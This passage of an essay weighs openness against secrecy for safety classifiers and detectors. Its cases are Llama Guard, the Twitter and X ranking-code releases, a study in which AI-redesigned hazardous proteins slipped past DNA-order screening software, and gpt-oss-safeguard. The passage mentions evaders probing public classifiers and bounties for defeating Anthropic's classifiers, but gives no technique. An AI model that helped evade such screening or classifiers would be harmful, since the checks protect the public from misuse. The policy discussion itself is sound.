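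Earlier, in December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a classifier for the requests people send to chatbots and the answers they get. Developers can change its list of harmful categories and download its parameters. Anyone can therefore test it for false alarms, for instance on posts in a particular dialect, without asking Meta, while outsiders cannot examine Anthropic's classifiers as freely.

### Ranking code at Twitter and X

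Social networks use ranking systems to decide which posts people see, and detection models supply some of the inputs. Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023. According to Fortune (2023), Elon Musk's reasons were that volunteers could improve the code and that people who suspected Twitter of secretly hiding their posts could check for themselves.

Twitter left the training data and model parameters out of its code release, along with any code that it thought would endanger users or help bad actors. It published the training code for four models that detect sexual images, sexual text, toxic language and abuse. In the accompanying notes, Twitter said it was withholding other models and rules because the field is adversarial.

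In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release highly redacted and incomplete, but saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. The omissions mattered most for the suspicion Musk had hoped to settle, because Twitter had withheld some of the safety rules that a person would want to see if their posts had disappeared from other people's feeds.

In January 2026 the company, by then called X, published the code of a new system. Musk promised an update every four weeks, with notes on what had changed (PPC Land, 2026). X released more code on 15 May, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, from the newsletter helloai. Glitchwire's *X Open-Sources Its Algorithm Again* lists what was still missing, including the thresholds, the age limits for posts, some components and the exact weight of each kind of reaction,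 so readers could see that replies counted for more than likes but not by how much.

X's new system relies on a neural network, while Twitter's old one used many handwritten rules. Source code shows the rules a programmer wrote, but not what a network has learned, which is stored in its parameters. X could therefore publish more of its code than Twitter did and still tell users less about why a post disappeared.

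### The study of DNA screening

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the software DNA manufacturers use to screen orders would recognise hazardous proteins redesigned with AI. The software missed thousands of variants. The researchers worked with screening companies and other organisations to update it, which improved detection.

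Microsoft, which led the project, had written a first technical report by October 2023, according to Horvitz in *The Paraphrase Project*. The article appeared in *Science* two years later, in October 2025, which gave the companies time to install a patch. Cylance had no such notice when Skylight published its bypass.

The researchers and the journal withheld some of the data and software. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), decides who has a legitimate reason to see them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it could be, so applicants who need only the less sensitive parts can be given only those. This arrangement lets other scientists check the work without Microsoft choosing who they are.

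A patch protects only the companies that install it, and Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) describes most screening as still voluntary and uneven. That is a reason to keep the sensitive material restricted even after the leading companies have fixed their software.

Researchers have since proposed similar tiers for other biological tools and data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello, which proposes basing access to each biological AI tool on its risk. A harmless tool could stay open to everyone.

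### Between open and closed

| Case | Public | Held back | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID for text | Code | Key, and the detector if the developer wishes | How the method works |
| SynthID for images | Description and test results | Trained models | Individual files, through the public detector |
| Constitutional classifiers | Method and test results | Trained classifiers | Which of their own requests Claude refuses |
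| gpt-oss-safeguard | Trained model | OpenAI's internal version, and a site's policy if it wishes | Verdicts under any policy they write |
| X's ranking system, 2026 | Code | Exact weights, thresholds and some components | Many of the signals, but not how much each counts |
| DNA-screening study | Article and main findings | Sensitive data and software | The full work, if IBBIS approves their application |

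Delaying a release works best when the owner can use the time to fix something, as the DNA-screening companies did. A developer could also publish a safety classifier after retiring it, much as the French benefits fund did with old versions of its score. Researchers would learn what kinds of mistakes the classifier had made. The developer would first have to test whether attacks on the old classifier still worked against the new one.

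Vetted access depends on the people who do the vetting. If they are too strict, a local newspaper may get nothing while a national one gets the best tools. Lax vetting may let in a forger. Leibowicz and colleagues would rather give outside parties a fixed number of queries than a copy of the model, because the owner can cut off a user but can't take back a copy. This is worse for researchers, since the owner sees every query and can end their investigation.

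An owner can also publish one model and run another, as Gmail now does with Magika. Outsiders who study the public model can't assume that the private one makes the same mistakes.

Bug bounties bring in outside testers without releasing the model, but the sponsor decides which failures earn a reward. Anthropic offered its bounties for defeating its classifiers, so a person who wanted to know how often the classifiers refuse harmless questions from nurses or chemistry teachers would have to study that unpaid. An outside auditor can choose broader questions, and regular tests can show whether a product gets worse. In August 2025, NIST began monthly tests for DNA screening with IBBIS, the research organisation MITRE, and SecureDNA, whose protocol keeps both the orders and its hazard list private.

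### The case for releasing the model

The strongest practical argument for openness is that small developers need protection too. A forum run by volunteers can't collect thousands of labelled examples or train a large classifier. But it can run the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, so its users' messages can stay on its own computer. ROOST, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on the release, describes the model as a permanent resource that nobody can withdraw. A forum that relied on a company's online service could lose its filter if the company raised the price or closed the service.

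Releasing a detector also brings in testers the owner wouldn't have thought to invite. They can look for unfair mistakes as well as missed offences and publish what they find without the owner's permission.

The main reply is that evaders can keep their copies permanently too. If someone finds a serious weakness, OpenAI can publish a better model but can't make every forum install it. Many sites may also share the weakness, as the 81 phone apps with the same face-checking model did. A company that runs its classifier only on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once and watch for people who seem to be testing it.

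This reply is more convincing for some harms than for others. A forum that misses a few insults can delete them the next morning, but a developer whose classifier lets through help with a biological weapon can't undo the damage. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on many labelled examples can do better on some complex risks, so a public model isn't always an adequate replacement for a private one. For the volunteers, though, the alternative to a public model is more often a list of banned words, which their users can work out in an afternoon, than a private classifier with a security team behind it.
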